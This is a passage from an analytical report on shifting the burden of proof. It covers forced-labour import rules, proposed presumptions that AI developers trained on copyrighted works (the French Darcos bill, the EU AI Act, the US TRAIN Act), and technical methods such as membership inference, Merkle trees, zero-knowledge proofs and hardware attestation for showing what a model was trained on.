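| Rule | Innocent products excluded | Tainted products excluded | Tainted products admitted |
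|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against all 1,000 | 285 | 45 | 5 |
| Presumption only after the trigger | 14.25 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| The same, but 60% of guilty makers can forge proof | 14.25 | 18 | 32 |
| The same as the second row, but only 40% of flagged innocent makers have adequate records | 28.5 | 40.5 | 9.5 |

The blanket presumption stops four or five more tainted products than the trigger does, but it also excludes about 271 more innocent ones, or roughly 60 for each extra tainted product stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each mistake is. *Burden of Proof* compares the choice to a doctor's decision about whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The doctor should consider how likely the patient is to be ill, how much treatment would help if they are, and how much it would harm them if they aren't. Someone who thought that one shipment made with forced labour did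 more harm than 60 wrongful exclusions would prefer the blanket rule.

The second row assumes independence, meaning that flagged products are as likely to have good records as unflagged ones, both among innocent products and among tainted ones. This could easily be false. A trigger based on a region or a supplier may mostly flag small companies with poor records, and the fourth row shows that this could double the number of innocent products excluded. The assumption could also err in the other direction for tainted products, because the makers skilled enough to avoid the trigger may also be the best forgers. Those it does flag would then be less likely than average to get past the examiner.

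Without a trigger, the same figures give 19 innocent products for each tainted one. Under Hay and Spier's formula, the burden should then stay with the accuser unless proof costs the accuser more than 19 times as much as it costs the maker. After the trigger, the two groups are nearly equal in size, so the maker should carry the burden if proof costs the accuser at least about 6% more than it costs the maker.

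But the formula assumes that the accuser already knows what the evidence shows. A customs agency doesn't, so it would have to pay to investigate innocent goods as well as tainted ones. On cost alone, that strengthens the case for making every importer prove its innocence, with or without a trigger. The formula leaves out wrongful exclusions because every innocent party in Hay and Spier's model has proof, and the 285 innocent products are the reason not to rely on the formula alone.

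### The due-process objection

Even with the trigger, about 14 products stay off the market although nobody has shown anything wrong with them. Their makers could reasonably complain that the government has accused them and then asked them to do its work. Wang's answer in *Camel Group* was that nobody has a constitutional right to import goods. That might not be enough to justify a rule that stopped a company from selling a model it had built at home, and it doesn't address whether the treatment is fair.

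Defenders of presumptions usually argue that the party bearing the burden of proof holds the records. This argument works better for a taxpayer than for an importer, whose most important records may belong to a Chinese mill that it has never dealt with and that Chinese law may forbid to answer. Likewise, the argument is stronger for a developer that trained a model itself than for one that fine-tuned somebody else's.

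Even where the reply is true, a court could order the company to hand over its records without shifting the burden of proof. American courts do this through discovery, which lets each side demand evidence from the other. Hay and Spier accept that discovery often makes the two sides' costs similar, but it can also leave the accuser searching through many files when the company already knows which ones matter. An American court has little practical power to make a mill in Xinjiang hand over evidence, so the case for shifting the burden is stronger against the mill than against a developer in California.

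A company that controls the records can also falsify them more easily, so the reply is only as good as the checks on the records. It also depends on the records existing. A company that knows about a presumption in advance can keep the necessary logs. If a legislature applies one to finished work, it may mostly punish companies for failing to predict the law.

If private parties can use the presumption, they may also bring weak claims to obtain settlements. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden will pay something to settle even a baseless case, to avoid the cost of disproving it. An innocent developer facing $200,000 in proof costs would save money by settling for $150,000, which could encourage further claims.

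Finally, a party that holds the records need not face a higher standard of proof, as the Supreme Court decided in *E.M.D. Sales*. A legislature could shift the burden and still let a maker win by showing that a clean origin is more likely than not. Suppose this raised the share of innocent makers who satisfy the examiner from 70% to 85%, and the share of guilty makers who do so from 10% to 20%. With the trigger in place, the number of innocent products excluded would fall from about 14 to 7, and four or five more tainted products would get in.

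## Should developers have to prove which works they did not train on?

Suppose a French novelist suspects that an AI company trained a model on her book without permission. To win a copyright case, she has to show that the company used the book, but the best evidence is the training dataset, which she cannot see. She can prompt the model, but a model trained on her book may never reproduce a recognisable sentence from it. Lawmakers in France, Brussels and Washington have proposed that, in certain circumstances, courts presume the developer used the work unless the developer proves otherwise.

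EU law also lets the novelist opt out of having her work mined, but she can't check whether AI companies comply. Since 2019 a directive has allowed text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of material, even for profit, as long as the miner has lawful access to the works and their owners have not opted out. AI companies rely on this exception to train their models. Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a French parliamentary report, describes opting out as close to useless in practice. There is no standard way to do it, owners often can't tell why a crawler is collecting their pages, and they can't verify that anyone respected their choice.

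Developers have therefore had little reason to negotiate. Maurel mentions OpenAI's agreement with *Le Monde* in 2024 and Mistral's with Agence France-Presse in 2025, but says licences hardly exist outside the press.

### What the published summaries leave out

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2026, the regulator can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*.

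Under the official template, developers have to list only the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, and the novelist's own website, with its three sample chapters, would probably be among the other 1.8 million. If her publisher's site is on the list, she learns that the developer took something from it, but not which pages. The name of a book collection doesn't tell her whether the developer trained on her book either, because a developer may filter a collection before training and drop her book.

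Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about any one source. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, covering the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether any are under copyright. For a large language model, the last answer is almost certainly yes, since copyright protects ordinary web pages automatically, so the novelist still wouldn't know whether her book was used.

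Such summaries may help expose a false general claim. If a company says it trained only on licensed text, but its summary lists thousands of news sites with which it has no contract, it should explain the discrepancy.

### The French bill

In December 2025, French senator Laure Darcos and colleagues from several parties introduced a bill that would add an article, L. 331-4-1, to the intellectual property code. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* traces the bill to the failure of national talks between rights holders and AI companies.

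Under the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), the court in any civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work as soon as one indication (*indice*) made that use plausible. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

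Maurel, the deputy in charge of the bill in the Assembly's culture committee, describes this as reversing the burden of proof. The presumption is therefore closer to Morgan's than to Thayer's, though unlike the UFLPA, the bill does not require clear and convincing evidence.

Maurel suggests several indications that might be enough:

- The developer is known to have used pirate libraries. He cites an American lawsuit over the millions of books that Anthropic took from collections such as LibGen.
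- The model has memorised the work. Researchers have induced several models to reproduce long extracts from copyrighted books.
- The output resembles the work, or imitates its author's style. His example is the wave of pictures in the manner of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that people generated with an OpenAI model in March 2025.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee adopted it unchanged on 2 June. The full Assembly has not voted on it. Each smaller political group controls the agenda for one day a year, and deputies drop whatever they have not reached by the end of that day. The bill was due for debate on such a day in June, but deputies had filed more than a hundred amendments to its single article. Most came from President Macron's party, Renaissance, according to Electron Libre's *Darcos Bill*. The performers' rights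 society Adami called this obstruction in its statement *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026).

The Socialist group put the bill on its own agenda for 19 November. The day before, the culture committee approved a compromise amendment, Burnod reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The far-right National Rally then filed a series of changes to it, which Burnod described in *PPL Darcos* (2026) as another attempt to slow the bill down. Deputies again ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

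A compromise may win votes, but it would take longer to pass, because the bill has to go back to the Senate if the Assembly changes the text. Maurel warned in June that only an unchanged text seemed likely to become law before parliament suspends its work for the 2027 presidential election.

### Use and infringement

The French bill presumes that a developer used a work, not that the developer infringed copyright. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, stressed this distinction in its March 2026 opinion. On its advice, the Senate replaced the word "exploited" with "used", because "exploited" suggested the right of reproduction, which only EU law may define.

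So even if the developer can't rebut the presumption, it may still win by arguing that the mining exception covered its training. The dispute would then be about how it obtained the book and whether the novelist had opted out. She can prove that she opted out, but she can't see how the developer got its copy, just as she couldn't see the dataset. The bill does not say who must prove how the copy was obtained.

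Opponents sometimes confuse whether a work was used with whether the use was lawful. Kasbarian (2026), in *Amendement N° 69*, proposed that the presumption should not apply where the provider had relied on the mining exception. But a company that relies on the exception has used the work. Under this amendment, the novelist would have to answer the company's defence before the presumption could help her prove that the company had used her work.

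The EU's Court of Justice may soon decide how much authors gain by proving that a developer used their work. A Hungarian court has asked it whether training a chatbot on press articles involves reproducing them, and whether the text and data mining exception applies. Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. If the court reads the exception broadly, many developers will be able to admit the use and owe nothing. ActuIA notes that Japanese law has allowed training on protected works by default since 2018. A presumption of use would therefore seldom help an author there.

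### Is one indication enough?

The Conseil d'État found no constitutional obstacle to the bill and no conflict with EU law, which generally leaves rules of evidence to national courts and legislatures. According to Maurel's account of the opinion, the Conseil did not object to a presumption based on a single indication, because the provider can rebut it. It also thought the bill would simplify access to the courts without obstructing AI development. The opinion is stronger evidence that France may adopt the rule than that the rule would catch the right companies.

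The strength of an indication that a developer used a work depends on how much more often it appears when the developer used the work than when it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trained on half of all published novels. People can extract a long verbatim passage from its model for 20% of the novels it used and for 0.1% of the others, because reviews quoted the passage. A novelist who finds such a passage from her book can be more than 99% sure that the developer used the book. Now suppose that the model can imitate the author's style for 60% of the novels the developer used and for 40% of the rest, because it learned from similar writers. A good imitation raises the probability that the developer used her book only from 50% to 60%.

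A judge might call the use plausible in both cases, but in the second, nearly all the support comes from the assumption that this developer used half of all novels, and hardly any from the imitation. A court that accepted style as an indication would be relying on the industry's general habits. That may do little injustice to a company that copied most of the web, but it is much less fair to one that bought licences for everything, since its model may also produce a passable imitation of an author whose work was not in its training data.

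Thevenot's *Amendement N° AC15* (2026) would have required several serious and concordant indications instead of one. This would have excluded most claims based on style alone. However, Article 1382 of the French civil code already lets judges infer a fact from serious, precise and concordant indications. The amendment would have obliged them to draw an inference they can already draw, so authors would gain less from it than from the bill.

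The committee rejected a stricter trigger proposed in *Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026), which had three required conditions: the work is similar to the system's declared or identifiable training data, the system can reproduce the work's characteristic elements, and there are no records from the provider showing that it excluded the work. The third condition is sensible because it rewards companies that keep records. But the novelist could rarely meet the first, because she can't see the training data and the public summary doesn't list books.

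Bothorel also proposed exempting any provider that met its transparency duties under the AI Act, in *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026). The committee rejected that too. The exemption would have given developers a good reason to publish their summaries on time, but it would also have let a company escape the presumption by publishing a summary that doesn't answer the author's question, even when it is complete and accurate.

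### Who would pay for the proof?

AI companies object that nobody can prove a work is absent from billions of scraped items. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article, calls such proof impossible and predicts more lawsuits and damage to French AI companies. Maurel answers that whoever builds a product is responsible for knowing what went into it, as in other industries, and that the bill would encourage developers to document their sources.

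A developer that kept its dataset can at least search it for a known book, so calling it "impossible" to prove that a work was not used seems too strong. How much such a search can prove is a technical question, and the bill does not settle what counts as use. For example, a dataset may not include the book itself but still contain long quotations from it in a hundred reviews.

Maurel's answer is weaker for models that already exist. The bill would apply to lawsuits pending when it takes effect, and a law passed in 2027 could not have encouraged developers to keep better records in 2023. A developer that discarded its logs innocently would be in the same position as one that discarded them to hide something.

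Small companies that build on somebody else's model have a further problem, because the presumption covers the provider of the model "or system". It could therefore reach a start-up that put its own software around another company's model and never saw the training data. Maurel's accounts of the bill's scope are not quite consistent. In his written commentary, he explains that the wording covers everyone in the chain of development and deployment. But he told the committee that the bill does not cover the whole chain, and that organisations that merely deploy a model, such as the defence ministry or the national employment agency, would easily clear themselves. That may be true of an agency that only uses a chatbot, but the start-up is less safe. The bill would be better if it let the start-up respond by identifying the original developer.

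Both Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, and Afnum, a digital trade association, oppose the bill, according to *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026). Other industry warnings are hard to assess. For example, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that companies claimed some models might leave France, but notes that the companies gave no example.

Supporters do not expect many authors to sue. SAIF's *Abandon de la PPL Darcos* (2026), a statement by a society representing nearly 9,000 visual artists, calls it unrealistic for a lone illustrator to take on a technology giant. SAIF wants the presumption so that collecting societies can bargain with AI companies for their members. Maurel similarly expects that developers who know they would carry the burden of proof will buy licences before anyone sues them.

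This is the same pressure that leads innocent defendants to settle weak claims. A developer that used most of the works in a society's catalogue ends up paying roughly what the artists should have received anyway, but a developer that used none of them pays for works it never used. The case for the bill therefore depends heavily on how common unlicensed training is. Maurel considers it nearly universal, and few developers have published enough to contradict him. But the rule would be most unfair to the companies that had taken the trouble to avoid unlicensed training, unless they could prove cheaply that they had done so.

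### Presumptions triggered by silence

Other presumptions depend on whether the developer answers a question, rather than on signs that it used a particular work.

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called on the European Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that developers have used protected works if the resolution's transparency obligations "have not been fully complied with" (*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026, paragraph 24). The presumption would cover both training and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while answering a user. The developer would also pay the legal costs of a rights holder who won. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can turn the request into a legislative proposal.

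Parliament wants developers to itemise every protected work they used, which goes far beyond the summary required by the AI Act. Since copyright needs no registration, a complete list for a model trained on the web would include millions of blog posts, product reviews and holiday photographs, many without a named author. Hardly any developer could be sure that its list was complete. If one omission counts as incomplete compliance, nearly every company would trigger the presumption for every relevant work, and the presumption would no longer distinguish companies that hide their data from those that made a mistake.

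The resolution also comes closer than the French bill to presuming infringement. One of its recitals says the presumption should bring "all applicable legal consequences" of infringing copyright. Read literally, that would give little protection to a developer that used a work lawfully but listed its sources badly.

In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained a generative model on her works. She would have to swear that she believed in good faith that it had, and the clerk of a federal court would then issue the subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records sufficient to identify them with certainty. If it failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied her work. Senator Peter Welch and colleagues from both parties introduced the current version in July 2025, and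 it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill does not say how strong its presumption would be, so the weaker kind in Rule 301 would probably apply. A developer could then ignore the subpoena, wait for the lawsuit and rebut the presumption with an engineer's testimony. Congress could prevent this by shifting the burden of persuasion, but the developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

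The EU has already enacted a presumption against parties that withhold evidence, though not for copyright. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. For example, if a robot lawnmower injures its owner's foot and she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That evidence might include records showing whether the images used to train the mower's camera software contained any bare feet. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the mower was defective, though the manufacturer can still rebut that presumption.

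The novelist could not use this directive, which compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Its presumption also concerns product defects rather than the source of training data. But its procedure would suit copyright claims well. The claimant has to present some evidence before the court orders disclosure, and the defendant can avoid the presumption by disclosing the evidence it has.

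| Measure | Trigger | Presumed fact | Rebuttal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bill | One indication that makes use plausible | The provider used the work | Proof that it did not | Passed by the Senate; no vote in the full Assembly |
| European Parliament resolution | Incomplete compliance with proposed transparency duties | Developers used the relevant works | Allowed, but not defined | Non-binding request |
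| TRAIN Act | Failure to comply with a subpoena | The developer copied the work | Allowed, but not defined | Bill in Congress |
| Product Liability Directive | Failure to disclose evidence, among other triggers | The product was defective | Proof that it was not | Enacted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

If a developer could easily have said whether it trained on a work, its silence is better evidence that it did than a resemblance between the work and the model's output. A company that has a searchable dataset and refuses to look for one novel probably expects to find it. This reasoning fails when the company has no records. It is unclear whether a developer that truthfully replied "we kept no list" would have complied with a TRAIN Act subpoena. If so, companies would be better off deleting their logs than keeping them.

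The Product Liability Directive partly deals with this problem. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose only the evidence it has. But if a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because the product is technically complex, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. A copyright version could do the same for an author who had found a long passage of her book in a model's output. It would also need a separate duty for developers to keep training records before anyone asks for them.

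## What could a developer show to prove what a model was trained on?

A long passage of a novel in a model's output can prove that the developer used the book, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the book wasn't used, however many prompts a tester tries. If one prompt in a million would draw out a recognisable passage, a tester who tried 10,000 random prompts would find nothing about 99% of the time. The developer could also make the passage harder to find by filtering the model's answers.

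To rebut a presumption of use, a developer needs evidence about the training itself. Tests of the finished model are more useful to the author.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. In membership inference, a tester runs a chapter of the novel through the model and checks the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If they are unusually high, the chapter may have been in the training data.

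Deciding what counts as an unusual score is difficult because a chapter full of clichés will score highly on any model. The tester needs to know how this model would have scored the chapter if the developer had left it out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can find this out for a large commercial model, since the training set is secret and retraining costs too much. The tester therefore can't say how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used the chapter.

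Some researchers estimate that error rate on texts written after the model's training ended, but newer texts also differ in content. An article about an event in 2023 contains names and dates that no older article does, so the test may only be telling old texts from new ones. According to *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), membership tests on language models do no better than chance when the texts used in training and the unused texts come from the same pool.

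Fine-tuned models are easier to test. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next word is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model usually gives the correct word a higher probability than the original model does, even at those places. The tester needs token probabilities, which some APIs do not reveal.

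Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of texts, such as a newspaper's whole archive, by combining weak evidence from many of them. It normally requires a second set of similar texts that the developer certainly did not use, and small differences between the two sets can make the result wrong. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers split one author's blog posts at random and fine-tuned a model on one part. The standard method still falsely indicated that the model had been trained on posts left out of its training data.

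*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's written answers. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its answers change. Material the model once learned and partly forgot tends to change its answers more than new material does. The test performed well at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even if that rate held outside the paper's experiments, 50 of every 1,000 publishers whose work a developer had never used would get a positive result.

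These tests are better suited to triggering a presumption than to rebutting one. Suppose a test flags 5% of the collections a developer did not use and 40% (an invented figure) of those it did. If a court starts out thinking use is 50% likely, a positive result raises that probability to about 89%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 39%. A positive result might therefore justify asking for the developer's records, but a negative one would be a poor defence, especially if the developer had chosen the test.

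Publishers can get stronger evidence by adding a random nine-digit number to each article before publication, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A tester later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the chance that the real number ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. The test doesn't help an innocent developer much, because a model that was trained on the article could also rank the number low if it hadn't memorised it.

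### Lists, signatures and ledgers

The simplest record a developer can offer is a data manifest, which lists each training dataset with its source, version, licence and collection date. An AI bill of materials lists this information in a standard machine-readable format, along with the code and any earlier models used. A start-up can then attach its supplier's list to its own, much as an importer maps its supply chain.

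A manifest proves only what the developer declared, so anyone relying on it has to trust that the developer didn't hide a pirated library by leaving it out. Even a list made in good faith may be wrong, because developers copy errors from the datasets they download. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems in widely used datasets.

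A developer can also sign its model. It computes a hash of the weights file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The signature doesn't show how the model was trained.

Build records connect a model to its inputs. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that starts with hashes of the dataset and the initial weights and ends with a hash of the finished model. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can rewrite an early entry without changing all the later ones. An auditor can confirm that the ledger is intact, but not that the training happened as described. A developer could list licensed books in the ledger and train on pirated ones. That would be harder if the company that rented out the computers also signed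 the entries, since both companies would then have to lie.

### Fixing the dataset before a dispute

If a developer publishes a hash of its dataset before training, it can't substitute a cleaner dataset after an author sues. The developer can also build the hash so that it can answer questions about one document without revealing the others.

In a toy version, four documents have the fingerprints 12, 33, 47 and 80, in ascending order. The rule for combining two numbers is to multiply the first by three, add the second and keep the last two digits.

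- 12 and 33 give 69, because 3 × 12 + 33 = 69.
- 47 and 80 give 21, because 3 × 47 + 80 = 221.
- 69 and 21 give 28, because 3 × 69 + 21 = 228.

The developer publishes 28. Later, a publisher asks whether the document with fingerprint 47 was in the dataset. The developer reveals 80 and 69. The publisher combines 47 with 80 to get 21, then combines 21 with 69 to get 28, which matches the published number. If the novelist's book has the fingerprint 40, the developer can show that it is not in the list by showing that 33 and 47 are neighbours. This second proof works only if somebody has checked that the whole list is in numerical order.

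This structure is a Merkle tree. The toy rule is easy to cheat, but nobody knows a practical way to find two datasets with the same hash under a good modern hash function. The developer needs to reveal only 20 numbers to prove that a collection of a million documents contains a particular one.

The published hash proves what was in the declared dataset on a certain date, and nobody has to take the developer's word for the date. But it doesn't show that the developer trained on that dataset, or only on that dataset, so it can't reveal an undisclosed one. The fingerprints also match only exact copies, so a copy of the novel with one corrected typo would appear to be absent. Under the common SHA-256 standard, adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes its hash from one beginning d7a8 to one beginning ef53.

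### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can connect a dataset to a model by repeating some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over its dataset, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

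Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 491,520 tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The procedure has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and derives a random seed from the hashes. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset would completely change the order, so the developer can't later find a different dataset to fit the same checkpoints.
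2. The verifier tests about 1% of the data against the checkpoints. Models briefly memorise what they have just trained on, so each portion of text should stand out most at the checkpoint that follows it.
3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large movement suggests unreported training.
4. The verifier re-runs suspicious segments, and some random ones, and checks that the weights end up close to the reported ones. They rarely match exactly, because of small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic.

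The new checks, in the first two parts, cost about 1.3% of the original training compute. Re-running segments costs extra.

The procedure caught invented checkpoints, as well as transcripts that joined two separate training runs. Hidden data is harder to catch. The memorisation test misses it because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% more data, from the code-sharing site GitHub, to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. But a developer could hide the extra movement by also leaving out some declared data, just as a mill can swap Xinjiang cotton for Brazilian and keep its accounts balanced.

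Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about a quarter of one step in their 18,000-step run. A verifier who re-ran one of the run's 18 segments at random would pick the one containing the novel about 6% of the time, and even then might mistake the novel's effect for ordinary variation between chips.

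Later researchers have reduced some of these weaknesses. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three different Nvidia chips, for models up to the size of GPT-2. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to its checkpoints. The verifier then chooses which segments of training to check using a random number that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, so the trainer cannot know in advance which segments will be checked.

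*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the biggest improvement so far, software that runs during training. It records a hash of every batch of data and a compressed sketch of the weights before and after each update, and it replays about 1% of the updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software almost always detected added, removed or substituted text in the amounts an attacker would need to corrupt a model, whereas Choi and colleagues' statistical test did not reliably detect additions.

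However, sampling is still likely to miss a small number of falsified updates. If a developer falsifies *k* updates and the software replays each with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is about 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for one, and the whole novel could fit in one large update. The verifier also has to trust an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer is the party being checked.

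These methods also do not cover everything that large developers do. Choi and colleagues' procedure excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because nobody can commit in advance to data that does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that developers can only partly randomise the order of their data if they deliberately present material in a fixed sequence. Two billion weights is still far fewer than the 405 billion in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

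### Proving the training without revealing the data

A verifier who re-runs training sees the developer's data, code and weights, so the developer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the developer to prove that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data. The developer expresses the training as equations, commits to the numbers in them, and answers random challenges that false numbers would almost certainly fail. The verifier has to trust the cryptography and the proof software, but not the developer or a chip maker. If the proof covers every training step, the developer can't use data outside the committed dataset in those steps.

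These proofs are still very slow to produce. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step on one training example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate that the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 examples would occupy one processor for 29 days, and the commitments would take more time. Xia and colleagues list a newer system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors, but its model size is not reported.

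*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts that text without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof shows nothing directly about the training data. The novelist could use it to make sure that a membership test ran on the real model, but the test would have the same error rates as any other membership test.

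*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for much larger models. The developer would commit to its dataset, starting weights and training procedure, and then to intermediate results throughout the run. Auditors would record traffic between the developer's machines, so that the developer could not invent a run, and would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. The paper estimates that this would add $2 million to $10 million to the developer's costs on a $100 million run.

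Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, at a useful scale. If that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning for now. Like the cheaper methods, it could miss a single novel because it checks only a sample of training steps.

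Zero-knowledge proofs may also reveal more than developers want. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that proofs of training usually expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep that procedure private.

### Letting the chips sign the record

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter through ordinary software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the program when it starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This attestation lets an outsider check which program is running.

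In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used this hardware to certify training data. Their program hashes each record as it enters protected memory, because someone could tamper with the files on the disk. The processor then signs a statement containing the hashes of the data and the finished model. They trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, in about seven hours on one Nvidia H100. Measuring and attesting added less than 6% to the training time, and at most 2.3% when they fine-tuned models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. Those figures exclude any slowdown from protected mode itself, because the comparison runs also used it.

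Attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and can cover every record instead of a sample. It requires trust in Intel, which made the main processor, and in Nvidia. The threat model of Chantasantitam and colleagues also excludes physical attacks, such as tampering with the connections to memory, and side-channel leaks, such as those through timing. A developer that owns the machines has plenty of opportunity to attack them physically, so the attestation is more convincing if someone else runs the data centre.

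The developer could also train a model without the novel on attested hardware, train it further on the novel elsewhere, and release the second version. An outsider with the released weights could detect this, because the hash of those weights would not match the signed one. If customers can reach the model only through an API, the hardware that runs it for them would need to attest to the signed hash.

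| Evidence | What it proves | Whom to trust | Can an undisclosed dataset escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest or bill of materials | What the developer declared | The developer | Yes |
| Signed weights and ledger | Who signed, and that nobody changed the record | Whoever signed | Yes |
| Published dataset hash | What the declared dataset contained on a date | The hash function | Yes |
| Re-run samples | That declared data produced the sampled steps | The verifier, and any recording software | A small one often can |
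| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | That committed data produced the weights | The cryptography and its software | Not during the proven steps |
| Hardware attestation | That certain software trained on data with a certain hash | Chip makers and the machines' operator | Not during the attested run, if the hardware is secure |

### Invoices and quantities

Customs officers can check an invoice against other companies' records, but fewer outsiders can confirm what a developer used to train a model. A newspaper that licensed its archive can confirm the sale, but not that the developer used nothing else. A developer that published a hash of its training records in advance can at least prove that, like an old bale list, they predate the dispute.

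Auditors can also compare the number of tokens processed in training with the number in the disclosed texts. The run in Choi and colleagues' experiment took 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.85 billion tokens in total. If a developer's log showed that total but its manifest listed only 7 billion tokens of text, the developer would have to explain the other 1.85 billion. It might have used some texts twice, which would be innocent and should appear in the log. This check could expose an undisclosed library, but probably not the novel, which would be only 0.0015% of the total. It also works only if the log gives the true number of steps.

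### Copies and synthetic data

Even a perfect proof of training begins with the files the developer committed to. It cannot show how the words got into them.

A developer that never downloads the novel from a pirate library might still collect it from a website where a fan has posted it under another title with a false free licence. The manifest would list the website and the licence, and an exact fingerprint search would miss the book if the fan had changed the formatting. A search for any run of 30 words from the novel would probably find the copy, but it would also find reviews that quote the book, and it would miss a translation.

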